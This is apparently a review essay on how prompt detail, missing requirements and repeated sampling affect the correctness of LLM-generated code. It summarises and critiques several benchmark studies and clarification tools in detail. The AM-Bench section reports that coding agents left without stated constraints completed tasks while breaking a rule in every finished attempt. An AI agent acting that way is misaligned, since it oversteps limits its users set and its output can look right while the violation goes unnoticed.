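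Models that had no part in the screening also improved, so screening doesn't explain the whole gain. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 0.300 on the original OpenMP prompts to 0.429 with 80% of the paragraphs. Developers who know which algorithm the code should use can therefore expect a benefit from naming it, but those who turn to a model because they don't know the algorithm can't write such a prompt.

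### When people write the detail themselves

Beginners often know what a program should do and still get bad code from a model. Teachers and students tend to blame the beginners' vocabulary. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests that explanation against another, that beginners leave out information the model needs. The study used 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had each completed one programming course. Each student saw a function's signature and a few test cases, described the function in words, learned whether the generated code passed, and could then try again.

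To test vocabulary, Lucchetti and colleagues swapped the terms for 12 programming concepts in 953 of the prompts and ran each version 200 times on three models. Replacing a student's odd term with the standard one never produced a reliable gain. Some swaps from a standard term to an odd one made results worse, especially calling a list a "set" or asking the function to "print" its result instead of returning it. These words change the task, since a set is a different data type and printing a value does not return it.

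To test the effect of information, the researchers listed the facts that a successful prompt for each problem tends to contain, which they call clues, and marked which clues each prompt had. One problem asks for a grocery bill with sales tax. A student explained how to multiply prices by quantities, add them up and apply the tax, but the code failed. One test expects 15.44, while the exact total is 15.4401. The code passed after the student added a sentence about shortening the result to two decimal places.

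| Model | All clues in the final prompt | At least one clue missing |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002 (the model the students used) | 90% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 46% |

The top row slightly overstates how well complete prompts work, because students stopped as soon as code-davinci-002 succeeded. The other rows avoid that problem and show gaps of 36 to 41 points. These gaps are still correlations. Students who include every clue may also describe things better in general, and Lucchetti and colleagues drew up the clues partly by studying prompts that had worked.

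The students' edits give firmer evidence that adding words helps when they contain new information. Many students got stuck in cycles, where changing the prompt led back to a failure they had already seen. Attempts with such a cycle succeeded 30% of the time, against 72% for the rest. Two thirds of the edits inside the cycles only reworded existing clues. Of the 44 attempts that escaped a cycle, 13 did so by adding a clue and 20 by adding detail to an existing one, while only 7 did so through a trivial change.

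In *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, Onagh and Nayebi (2026) assigned the amount of detail at random. Their 72 participants had all studied requirements engineering, the practice of writing down what software must do. Each used ChatGPT-4o to build one of two small Python programs, which either found free meeting slots or checked whether resources cover a set of requests. The task descriptions were deliberately vague. For example, the meeting task mentions "typical working hours" without specifying them. Participants in two of the three groups had to fill in a template before prompting.

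| Group | What the template asked for | Hidden tests failed, out of 33 |
|---|---|---|
| No template | Nothing | 21.54 |
| Light template | Goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints, assumptions | 19.67 |
| Full template | Goal, inputs, outputs, functional requirements, constraints, properties that must always hold, forbidden behaviour, edge cases, tie-breaking rules | 11.38 |

The light template hardly helped, perhaps because much of it repeats the task text. The full template required people to answer questions that the task text left open, and failures fell by nearly half. Unlike the prompts of Zi and colleagues, these prompts contained no hints from a reference solution. Still, only one of the 24 people with the full template passed every test, because the tests checked for particular answers to questions that each participant had to decide alone.

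The difference between the three groups is highly significant in a plain comparison, but the evidence is weaker in a statistical model that adjusts for the task. In that model, the full template cut failures by 52%, with a range of 7% to 76%. The result is no longer significant once Onagh and Nayebi correct for the number of comparisons.

They also rank the kinds of detail by how strongly each is associated with passing tests. Functional requirements come first, with an odds ratio of 2.80 (the odds of passing a test were 2.8 times as high when the specification included them). Always-true properties and forbidden behaviour follow at 2.62 each, and acceptance criteria come last at 0.37, so they apparently do harm. The ranking is mostly an artefact of the templates. People with the full template passed 21.62 tests for every 11.38 they failed, and those with the light one passed 13.33 for every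 19.67. Dividing the first ratio by the second also gives 2.80. Acceptance criteria appear only in the light template, and 0.37 is close to the inverse of 2.80. The odds ratios therefore mostly repeat the comparison between the two groups, and we can't tell from them which line of the full template made the difference.

The detail also affected how people judged their code. Without a template, participants overestimated their code's score on the hidden tests by about 23 percentage points. With the full template, their code was better, but they underestimated its score by about 22 points.

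### Taking one requirement away

In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and damaged finished prompts. They used GPT-5-mini to make three damaged versions of every problem in HumanEval and of 1,055 contest problems in LiveCodeBench. Ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and several open models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, then answered the original and damaged prompts. The examples in the table come from a HumanEval task to insert a number between the neighbouring elements of a list.

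| Damage | Example | Change on HumanEval, in points | Change on LiveCodeBench, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| One requirement removed | "between every two consecutive elements" becomes "into the input list" | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Vaguer wording | `intersperse(numbers, delimeter)` becomes `place_between(items, filler)` | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| Formatting noise | Misspellings, a missing colon, broken indentation | about −1 | −0.4 |

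The changes are averages over the ten models. (The running text gives −1.5 for formatting on HumanEval, but the individual models' results average about −1.) Stronger models lost points too. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5-mini each lost 9.7 points on HumanEval when a requirement was removed, and GPT-5-mini had the largest loss of any model on LiveCodeBench, 4.0 points.

Some models rely on a good function name as part of the task description, so part of the drop in scores from vaguer wording came from renaming the function. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.7% on the original HumanEval prompts, 96.3% when only the description changed, and 89.0% when the name changed too. Most of GPT-5-mini's drop came from the change to the description.

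Akli and colleagues attribute the gap between the benchmarks to redundancy. A HumanEval prompt is a short note, while a LiveCodeBench prompt has a description, input limits, a format section and worked samples, which often repeat the same information. One LiveCodeBench problem asks for the smallest possible sum of *n* distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to *k*. Without the words "distinct positive", the sample for *n* = 5 and *k* = 4 still gives the answer as 18, which is 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6. If repeats were allowed, five ones would give 5, so a careful reader can recover the missing rule from the sample.

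The redundancy explanation is plausible, and it supports the common habit of including examples. But the two benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in how familiar the models are with them, and Akli and colleagues did not test redundancy directly by removing the repeated sections from LiveCodeBench prompts. Their counts of individual results also weaken the explanation. A small average change can hide many tasks that changed from fail to pass, offset by others that changed from pass to fail. The table totals these changes across the ten models.

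| | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers with the original prompt | about 1,200 of 1,640 | about 2,580 of 10,550 |
| One requirement removed: fixed / broken | 47 / 240 | 294 / 387 |
| Vaguer wording: fixed / broken | 79 / 195 | 411 / 429 |

Removing a requirement broke 20% of the correct answers on HumanEval and 15% on LiveCodeBench. Vaguer wording broke 16% on HumanEval and 17% on LiveCodeBench. LiveCodeBench's richer prompts therefore gave correct answers little or no protection. The benchmarks differ far more in how many wrong answers the changes fixed. With the original prompts, the models had failed nearly 8,000 times on LiveCodeBench and only about 440 times on HumanEval, so LiveCodeBench had many more failures to fix. Much of its near-zero average change comes from that larger pool.

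(Akli and colleagues describe the fixes and breaks on LiveCodeBench as nearly balanced even when a requirement is missing, with a ratio of 0.89. That is the average of ten separate ratios, which StarCoder2-15B, with 24 fixes and 12 breaks, pulls upward. The pooled counts, 294 and 387, give 0.76.)

### Can a correct detail mislead the model?

Some of the fixes look like cases where the full prompt misled a model. The main example is a problem about a network of roads between cities, in which the program must find the length of the shortest trip that visits every city. A round trip uses each road twice. The traveller doesn't have to come back, so the shortest trip leaves out the return along the longest path in the network, and the answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the length of that path.

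In the sample, the roads have a total length of 9 and the longest path is 7, so the answer is 2 × 9 − 7 = 11. With the original prompt, the model instead subtracted the longest single road and got 2 × 9 − 4 = 14. When Akli and colleagues deleted the line limiting each road to a length between 1 and 10<sup>9</sup>, the model wrote the correct program, which searches for the longest path.

They explain that the limit, together with a warning in the sample about numbers growing too large, introduced the idea of a maximum road length. They add, incorrectly, that the wrong formula would be right for networks where all the roads meet in one city. Three roads of length 2, 3 and 4 that meet in one city fit the sample's numbers exactly, and their longest path is 3 + 4 = 7. The first program was simply wrong, and the model may or may not have made the same mistake again with the same prompt.

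In a second example, a model working on a problem about exchanging each country's currency for that of the next processed the exchanges from last to first, so money received in one exchange was never carried into the next. When "currency" became "resource" and "countries" became "entities", the model processed the exchanges from first to last and got the right answer. Akli and colleagues think the financial vocabulary suggested the reverse order.

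Neither explanation can be tested without knowing how often the answer changes when the same prompt is run again. Akli and colleagues did not measure this. They took one answer per prompt at temperature 0 and assumed that a second run would be identical, but hosted models often give different answers even at that setting. They acknowledge that small flips may reflect variation in the output.

Their formatting test gives a rough idea of the background rate of flips, since misspellings and missing colons seldom change what a task requires. They don't list its flips separately, but subtracting the other two kinds of damage from their overall totals leaves 296 fixes and 338 breaks on LiveCodeBench, which matches the reported drop of 0.4 points. Removing a requirement produced 294 fixes and 387 breaks. The formatting errors therefore fixed about as many programs as removing a requirement did,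 and broke almost as many. Most of the flips probably happen because any edit can easily change whether a borderline answer passes.

Akli and colleagues rely on agreement between models to rule out chance. After a requirement was deleted, 27 LiveCodeBench tasks changed from fail to pass in at least two models, but about 30 would have done so if each model's fixes had fallen on tasks at random. With vaguer wording the count was 69, compared with a little under 60 expected by chance. Chance agreement is even more likely than these estimates suggest, because a model's fixes can't fall on tasks it already solves or on ones far beyond its ability. The agreement is therefore no evidence that deleting requirements helps, and only slight evidence that some words mislead several models.

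Claude Sonnet 4 got 54 programs right only after a requirement was removed from the prompt. Of these, 21 had originally failed because they read the input in the wrong format, although their algorithms were correct. Such an error could easily appear in one run of a prompt and not in another, so removing the requirement may not have fixed these programs.

Some real prompts do contain misleading details. Lucchetti and colleagues describe a student's prompt that contained every clue for summing the masses of the planets in a table and still failed. The function's parameter was called `planets`, and the student had written that the code should act if the key is a planet. The model turned this into `if key in planets`, which is true for every key in the table. A different parameter name, or an example with an entry that isn't a planet, might well have avoided the error.

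### Tests on models from 2026

Newer, stronger models than those above still can't fill gaps in the prompt by themselves on large tasks. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 software projects based on real commissions from the freelance platform Upwork, each of which paid at least $4,000. Coding agents received the client's incomplete opening request and had to deliver working software. The study tested two models under three conditions, in one of which the agent could first question a simulated client who knew all the requirements.

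| Share of the 100 projects that passed every acceptance test | Opening request only | Questions to the client first | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Some of the failures in the first column are unavoidable, because the tests require the program to start in a specific way and produce output in a specific format, which a model cannot infer if nobody has described them. Asking questions closed 62% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The best model in the study, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67% of the projects after asking questions. Even with complete requirements, the two cheaper models failed at least a quarter of the projects, so they also had trouble with implementation.

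Models also seldom guess a missing detail correctly. In *IdeaAMBIG* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had to complete descriptions of research methods, each missing one important detail, so that they could be implemented. It recovered the missing detail in 14% of cases on its own and in 98% when given the answer. In a smaller test with 20 descriptions, supplying the detail also made the resulting code more likely to run and closer to the original method.

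*ICAE-Bench* (2026) tests agents that rebuild whole software projects from a requirements document. In its 50-project subset, the complete document averages about 6,200 tokens and the vaguest version about 270. Four of the six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, did best with the complete document despite its length. Those four did worse with the vague version plus a list of questions and answers that supplied everything it had left out. Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax-M2.5 did not follow this pattern, and scores did not rise steadily with each added level of detail. Facts seem to help most when they are organised as one coherent text, which experiments on layout test more directly.

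Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, studied which kind of gap in a task description does the most harm. They took 48 tasks that agents carry out with command-line and other tools, and either blurred or removed the goal, the context or the constraints of each. Only some of the tasks involve writing code. Five models, each running in four agent programs, attempted every version three times.

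| Version of the task | Success when vague | Success when missing |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which input to use | 27.8% | 19.4% |
| Constraints, such as what the agent may not touch | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Agents given the full task description succeeded in 76.5% of attempts. Agents that had not been told the constraints still finished the work in 77.5% of attempts, but every finished attempt broke a rule, so their success rate was zero. The evaluators had set up tools that tempted agents to break the rules, so such failures would be less common in ordinary work. The result still shows why missing constraints are hard to notice, since the job gets done and the output can look right.

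AM-Bench is also one of the few experiments on detail that repeat each attempt. Across the six incomplete versions, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 23.7% of attempts. It succeeded at least once in three attempts on 36.1% of the cases and every time on 12.3%, so it failed at least once on about two thirds of the cases it could solve. Agents therefore often succeed only intermittently when the task has gaps, but these figures cover only incomplete prompts and do not measure how much more consistent the same agents become when the gaps are filled.

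## Repeated sampling of underspecified prompts: code that is consistent but wrong

When code generated from an incomplete prompt works on one attempt and fails on the next, the variation is a sign of a gap in the wording. Several tools for finding unclear prompts rely on this variation, so they miss the gap if a model fills it in the same wrong way every time.

### Disagreement as a warning sign

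The tool in *ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) relies on an explicit assumption that a model's programs for a clear requirement may look different but usually return the same outputs, while its programs for an unclear requirement behave differently. In one example, a request to sort a list leaves out the direction, so some programs should sort in ascending order and others in descending order.

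The tool asks a model for difficult inputs to the function, then generates many more by making small changes suited to each data type, such as adding 1 to a number, repeating an item in a list or cutting a piece out of a string. It runs every sampled program on all the inputs and groups the programs whose outputs are identical. If there is more than one group, it treats the requirement as unclear.

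The grouping depends on the inputs. MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises for beginners, has a task that asks for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. The task can be read in at least three ways.

| Reading | Result for `[7, 3, "fig"]` | Result for `[7, 9.5, "fig"]` |
|---|---|---|
| Largest integer | 7 | 7 |
| Largest number of any kind | 7 | 9.5 |
| Last string in alphabetical order | "fig" | "fig" |

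With only the first list as a test, the first two readings would fall into one group.

Disagreement can also expose ordinary mistakes, because two programs that return different outputs for the same input can't both be correct. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, turn this into a bound. Let *E* be the probability that a sampled program gives the wrong output on a random input, and *I* the probability that two sampled programs give different outputs on it. The outputs can differ only if at least one is wrong, and each is wrong with probability *E*, so

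$$I \le 2E$$

If two sampled programs disagree on 30% of inputs, their average error rate must be at least 15%. But low disagreement does not imply a low error rate. If every program gives the same wrong output as the others on every input, the disagreement rate *I* is 0 and the error rate *E* is 1.

Valentin and colleagues tested disagreement between programs as a sign of error, using 16 models and ten programs per task. Programs disagreed on 69% of the MBPP tasks where a model made errors, and on 66% of those in HumanEval. Sampling fifty programs per task raised detection by eight percentage points. The researchers report no false alarms, but this is because they define one correct function for each task and count any departure from it as an error. A user might not care about the inputs on which two programs differ. The more serious limitation is that about a third of the tasks with errors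 showed no disagreement.

### Prompts damaged on purpose

In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), Richter and Papadakis tested directly whether unclear prompts lead to disagreement. They took their unclear MBPP prompts from *When Prompts Go Wrong* (2025), in which Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite every MBPP and HumanEval description in three ways.

| Original | Incomplete | Ambiguous | Contradictory |
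|---|---|---|---|
| get the n smallest items from a dataset | get items from a dataset | select the smallest of a data group | get the n smallest items from a dataset, but return one item only |
| check whether the two numbers differ at one bit position only or not | check if two numbers differ | checks if two numerical values are distinguishable through a minimal binary alteration | check whether two numbers differ at one bit position or two |

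Five researchers reviewed the rewritten prompts. They rated 85% as something a user might plausibly write and found the intended flaw in 93%, and the team corrected the rest by hand. On HumanEval, GPT-4 solved 73.8% of tasks with the original descriptions, 45.1% with incomplete ones, 34.8% with ambiguous ones and 6.7% with contradictory ones. Most of the failures were silent. With ambiguous descriptions, 99% of the programs ran without an error, but about 65% returned wrong results.

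The MBPP scores in the same study are harder to interpret. GPT-4 solved 38.6% of the tasks with the original descriptions, whereas Mu and colleagues measured 71% for a GPT-4 model on a hand-checked part of the same benchmark. Something other than the wording probably caused many of the failures behind the lower score.

Larbi and colleagues also asked seven models to sort 300 original and 300 damaged descriptions into clear and unclear. The correlation between a model's verdicts and the correct labels never exceeded 0.47, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect. When the models had to explain what was unclear, they almost always pointed to something irrelevant. Since models are poor at judging a description directly, comparing the programs they write from it looks like a promising alternative.

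Richter and Papadakis tried it with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, all released in 2025. They used 378 MBPP tasks, 164 HumanEval tasks and 182 LiveCodeBench problems published since January 2025. The damaged versions of the HumanEval and LiveCodeBench prompts came from Akli and colleagues. Richter and Papadakis sampled up to 25 answers per prompt from each model at temperature 0.8 and grouped the answers using the benchmarks' own test inputs.

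The assumption held on average. In the comparison charted for Claude Sonnet 4.5, two programs sampled from a damaged prompt disagreed 2.79 times as often as two sampled from the original. But after ten samples, 50% to 73% of the damaged MBPP tasks still had only one behaviour, depending on the model and the kind of damage.

Richter and Papadakis call this semantic collapse, and *detrimental* semantic collapse when the single behaviour is wrong. Detrimental collapse affected 23% to 55% of the damaged MBPP tasks, compared with 10% to 16% of the originals. On HumanEval, it affected about 3% of the original tasks, and damage raised the rate by up to 3.67 times. On LiveCodeBench, the rate was 18% to 32% with the original prompts and hardly changed with the damaged ones.

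The results for GPT-4.1-mini show how useful agreement is to someone who can't see the hidden tests. The last column is the third column divided by the second.

| Damaged prompts, ten samples each | Tasks with one behaviour | Tasks with one behaviour, and it is wrong | Chance that a unanimous answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 50.3% | 23.0% | 46% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 56.1% | 32.3% | 58% |
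| MBPP, contradictory | 57.1% | 49.7% | 87% |
| HumanEval | 76.2% | 11.0% | 14% |
| LiveCodeBench | 53.3% | 31.9% | 60% |

HumanEval is the exception probably because its prompts include worked examples, which make up for some of the missing wording, and because its tasks are easy for these models. LiveCodeBench prompts include examples too, but its problems are much harder.

Sampling an ambiguous prompt repeatedly recovers little of the lost accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 44.0% of MBPP tasks with ambiguous prompts in one attempt and 52.1% in at least one of 25, compared with 79.7% in one attempt with the original prompts. Using a stronger model did not make damaged prompts easier to detect. All 25 samples from Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved the same way on 53% to 62% of the MBPP tasks with damaged prompts, compared with 44% to 50% for GPT-4.1-mini.

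The rates for damaged prompts probably overstate how often consistent code hides a real ambiguity. "Check if two numbers differ" has one obvious meaning, and a model that checks for inequality in all ten samples has done what the prompt asked. Its code fails because the hidden tests still check for a difference of exactly one bit. The contradictory prompts have this problem to a greater degree. A program that returns one item, as the prompt demands, fails tests that expect several. In such cases the prompt describes a different task, and no method based only on the model's programs could recover the original one.

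The undamaged prompts, such as the mixed-list task, are better evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned the largest number of any kind in every trial, while the tests required the largest integer. A developer who sampled the prompt repeatedly would see the samples agree perfectly. Richter and Papadakis give 12 original MBPP tasks as examples of unclear, missing or contradictory requirements. Detrimental collapse affected roughly 40 to 60 of the 378 tasks, so in many of the remaining collapses the model may have repeated the same mistake on a clear prompt. The high rate on LiveCodeBench almost certainly reflects difficulty too.

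### How many matching samples are enough?

Ten matching programs do not rule out a second behaviour. Suppose that a model would depart from the behaviour seen so far in more than a share ε of its runs. The chance that *k* independent runs all miss the departure is then less than (1 − ε)<sup>*k*</sup>. Requiring this chance to be at most δ gives the number of samples needed, rounded up:

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\varepsilon)} \right\rceil$$

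Valentin and colleagues derived the bound, and Richter and Papadakis apply it to collapse. For 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) that another behaviour would occur in at most 1% of runs (ε = 0.01), the formula gives −2.996 / −0.01005 = 298.1, which rounds up to 299 samples. Solving for ε instead gives the risk that remains after fewer samples.

| Matching samples | Share of runs in which another behaviour could still appear (95% confidence) |
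|---|---|
| 5 | up to 45% |
| 10 | up to 26% |
| 25 | up to 11% |
| 299 | up to 1% |

Richter and Papadakis put the cost of one pass through the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about $1.30. Ten samples per task cost $13.04, and 300 would cost more than $391. Even if all 300 programs for a task agreed, that would only limit how likely another sample is to differ, and all 300 could still be wrong.

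It also requires independent samples, and one series of results does not look independent. With Qwen3 and the ambiguous MBPP prompts, the share of tasks where every sample behaved the same way was 85.7% after five samples, 73.0% after ten and 23.8% after 25. If the samples were independent, each extra one should reveal a second behaviour on fewer new tasks than the one before. Instead, the rate rose from 2.5% of tasks per sample between the fifth and tenth samples to 3.3% between the tenth and 25th. A provider that stores and reuses answers could make early samples too alike, but Richter and Papadakis varied their sessions and access keys to prevent this. Some of the Qwen3 results may also be misprints, because its pass rates on the incomplete prompts are identical to GPT-4.1-mini's at all four sample sizes.

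With the original prompts, a single GPT-4.1-mini attempt failed on 24.1% of MBPP tasks. On 11.1% of tasks, all ten samples had the same wrong behaviour, so by this estimate sampling would miss nearly half of the failures. With 25 samples, the share of tasks with one consistent wrong behaviour fell to 8.5%, or about a third of the failures, close to the share that Valentin and colleagues missed.

Temperature also affects the result. With ten samples per task, GPT-4.1-mini produced detrimental collapse at these rates:

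| Temperature | MBPP | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15.1% | 6.1% | 38.5% |
| 0.6 | 11.1% | 3.0% | 37.4% |
| 0.8 | 11.1% | 3.0% | 32.4% |
| 1.0 | 10.3% | 3.0% | 30.1% |

Developers who lower the temperature to get steadier code therefore lose some of the disagreement between samples that would have alerted them to a problem. Raising the temperature costs nothing extra, but it helps only a little, and most of the cases where samples agree on wrong code remain even at 1.0.

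In ordinary use, no benchmark tests supply the inputs, so a model has to generate them too. When Richter and Papadakis switched to 1,000 generated inputs per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of detrimental collapse rose by a further 3% to 14% on most of the damaged benchmarks, because the generated inputs exposed fewer differences between wrong programs. On LiveCodeBench the rate fell by about half. They suggest that the generated inputs there better matched the model's own understanding of the task.

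### Asking a question when the samples disagree

When ClarifyGPT finds more than one group, it shows a model one program from each and asks it to write questions that would resolve the differences between them. For the sorting task, the only question was whether the order should be ascending or descending. ClarifyGPT then adds the answers to the description and generates the code again.

Mu and colleagues tested a tool that asks clarifying questions about unclear tasks, using GPT-4, 427 MBPP tasks and ten human participants. The tool flagged 140 of the tasks as unclear and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Pass@1 over all the tasks rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. Part of the gain may have come from letting participants see the benchmark's test cases as they answered, since they could pass on details that the scoring would check. The questions also depended on worked examples in the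 tool's prompts. Across four benchmarks with simulated answers, GPT-4's average rose from 68.0% to 75.8% with three examples per prompt, but only to 68.6% with none.

Richter and Papadakis simulated the same procedure with GPT-4.1-mini. A second model, which knew the intended program, played the user. Whenever ten samples disagreed, GPT-4.1-mini asked a question, and the exchange continued until the samples matched. On the ambiguous MBPP prompts, the success rate rose from 36.4% to 46.8% after one question and to 51.3% by the end, compared with 75.8% on the original prompts.

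The shortfall comes from tasks that never triggered a question, because all ten samples agreed on a wrong behaviour at the start, and from tasks that triggered questions but still ended with a wrong program. Subtracting the unanimous tasks in the earlier table from the final results separates the two groups.

| Damaged prompts | Success before questions | Success after questions | Questions asked, ended right | Questions asked, ended wrong | No question asked, wrong |
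|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, ambiguous | 36.4% | 51.3% | 24.0% | 25.7% | 23.0% |
| MBPP, incomplete | 32.7% | 51.3% | 27.5% | 16.4% | 32.3% |
| MBPP, contradictory | 11.2% | 13.8% | 6.4% | 36.5% | 49.7% |
| HumanEval | 71.4% | 82.9% | 17.7% | 6.1% | 11.0% |
| LiveCodeBench | 25.2% | 26.4% | 5.0% | 41.7% | 31.9% |

On the ambiguous MBPP prompts, the final code was wrong on more than half of the tasks where the model asked questions, even though the simulated user had the right answer. Richter and Papadakis explain that the model bases its questions on differences between its own programs. If all the programs share a basic misreading and differ only on empty lists, the model asks about empty lists. Once it has the answer, the programs match but still contain the misreading.

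A tool could ask questions without waiting for samples to disagree. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), the model CLARITI asks a simulated user questions before any coding starts. Its training rewarded questions that matter to the task and that the user can answer. On incomplete software engineering tasks, it matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.80% while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

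Coding agents seldom ask for missing information on their own. Huang and colleagues counted explicit requests for information in runs where the goal, context or constraints were vague or missing. Three of the four agent programs asked in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs, and the fourth in 26.6%. To estimate how much answers would have helped, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which the agent asked with the same system's average on the complete task. The estimated success rate rose from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0% to 3.2% when the constraints were missing. Agents without a goal get stuck and sometimes notice, but they have little reason to ask about missing constraints.

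### Checking the code against the prompt's own examples

Another way to detect a wrong but unanimous answer is to compare it with information already in the prompt. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, describe a task to delete "repeating" connections in a network. This could mean deleting every copy of a connection that appears more than once, or keeping the first copy. The prompt's example supports the first reading, but all 20 programs that DeepSeek-V3 wrote followed the second.

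ClarifyGPT would accept those programs because they agree. Jia and colleagues' tool, SpecFix, also runs them on the prompt's example, where they fail. It works in four steps:

1. It samples 20 programs and groups them by behaviour.
2. If any group passes all the examples in the prompt, it selects the largest such group.
3. If none does, it repairs a program from the largest group until it passes the examples.
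4. It gives a model the selected program and the rejected ones, and asks for the smallest change to the description that permits only the selected behaviour.

For the network task, SpecFix added an instruction to keep only connections that appear exactly once, and DeepSeek-V3 then wrote correct code every time. In another task, the phrase "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels" left it unclear whether both steps apply to vowels, and only 10% of DeepSeek-V3's programs were correct. Adding the word "Additionally" between the steps raised this to 100%.

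Jia and colleagues tested SpecFix with three models on versions of HumanEval and MBPP that have more tests. It changed about 24% of the descriptions, and pass@1 on those rose by an average of 15 percentage points. The average gain over all tasks was 3.6 points. They report an overall figure of 4.3% as an absolute increase, but it matches the relative increase. Programs generated repeatedly from the same description also became more alike, so stability and correctness improved together in this case.

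Jia and colleagues tested each half of the method separately with GPT-4o on HumanEval. Reducing disagreement alone improved pass@1 by 0.9% in relative terms, matching the examples alone improved it by 4.2%, and doing both improved it by 6.8%. Most of the benefit therefore came from information in the prompt that the model had not used.

They also compared SpecFix with a version of ClarifyGPT that answers its own questions using the prompt's examples. The results are relevant to the difference between length and detail.

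| GPT-4o on HumanEval | Growth in description length | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original descriptions | none | 82.0% |
| Added questions and answers | 262% | 82.3% |
| SpecFix | 66% | 87.6% |

The questions and answers nearly quadrupled the length of the descriptions but hardly changed the score, because many were unrelated to the point on which the programs differed.

Specine, the system in Tian and Chen's *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation* (2026), also starts from failed tests. It runs a model's first program on the examples in the prompt and on tests that a second model writes from the same description. If any test fails, a model translates the program back into a structured list of requirements, which shows how the first model understood the task. Specine compares this list with the original description and adds whatever is missing, following ten rules on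 matters such as input limits, key terms and edge cases. It repeats the process up to ten times and keeps the best program.

Tian and Chen tested Specine on contest problems with four older models. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 47.7% of 300 APPS problems with a plain prompt, 55.7% with the best of ten rival methods and 65.3% with Specine. Specine used about 14.4 million tokens across the whole evaluation with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.6 million for plain prompts. Many real prompts come without tests, but on APPS Specine could run three of the benchmark's hidden tests as examples, which Tian and Chen left out of the scoring.

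SpecFix and Specine can correct a misreading shared by every sample only if a test contradicts it. In the mixed-list task, an example with `[7, 3, "fig"]` would not help, because 7 is both the largest integer and the largest number. A model that writes tests from the same description may well give 9.5 as the expected result for `[7, 9.5, "fig"]`, and the wrong program would then pass. The expected result for that list has to come from someone who knows that the function should return 7.

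## Experiments that add text or rules without adding task detail

The additions that improved code in the experiments described so far gave the model information about the task, such as how to treat mixed data types or which algorithm to use. Real prompts also contain a lot of text without such information. A company's system prompt may ask for careful error handling in every function, and a programming tool may paste in files unrelated to the request. General rules can conflict with the task or with one another, and irrelevant text can interfere but not help.

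### Adding one general rule at a time

Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, wrote five system prompts. Each repeats the previous one and adds a rule that would suit almost any function.

| Prompt | What it adds | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A request for an executable method from a "highly skilled code generator" | 21 |
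| 2 | Follow the signature, parameters and output type in the description | 48 |
| 3 | Handle invalid inputs and runtime problems | 69 |
| 4 | Think step by step first, and keep the reasoning private | 100 |
| 5 | The code "must handle sufficient edge cases to pass all potential unit tests" | 117 |

The last rule asks for every edge case the tests might check and names none of them.

The test tasks came from CoderEval, a benchmark of 230 Java and 230 Python functions. Cheng and Mastropaolo tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, a family of open models trained for programming, and GPT-OSS-20B, a general-purpose open model from OpenAI. They ran each of five prompts with no examples, with three fixed examples, and with three examples chosen for their similarity to the task. They scored a single attempt at temperature 0, a single attempt at temperature 1, and the best of five attempts at temperature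 1. The four models, five prompts, three example settings, two languages and three scoring methods made 360 configurations.

The table shows the results without examples. Each cell gives pass@1 in percent at temperature 0, then at temperature 1.

| Model and language | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Prompt 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, Java | 32.6 / 28.3 | 35.7 / 24.3 | 27.4 / 25.2 | 27.0 / 20.9 | 26.5 / 20.9 |
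| Qwen 7B, Java | 32.6 / 26.1 | 36.5 / 29.6 | 35.7 / 32.6 | 36.1 / 30.0 | 35.2 / 31.3 |
| Qwen 32B, Java | 37.4 / 36.5 | 37.4 / 34.8 | 41.7 / 40.4 | 42.6 / 40.0 | 39.6 / 38.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Java | 39.6 / 37.8 | 42.2 / 41.3 | 37.8 / 40.0 | 40.4 / 39.6 | 40.0 / 42.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Python | 18.7 / 17.0 | 19.1 / 15.2 | 15.2 / 13.0 | 15.7 / 12.6 | 14.8 / 12.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Python | 19.6 / 19.6 | 20.9 / 17.0 | 20.0 / 16.1 | 20.4 / 20.0 | 22.6 / 19.1 |
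| Qwen 32B, Python | 23.9 / 24.3 | 26.5 / 24.8 | 24.3 / 23.0 | 23.9 / 23.0 | 24.3 / 23.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Python | 20.9 / 25.7 | 24.3 / 23.5 | 20.4 / 24.8 | 22.6 / 23.5 | 17.0 / 23.9 |

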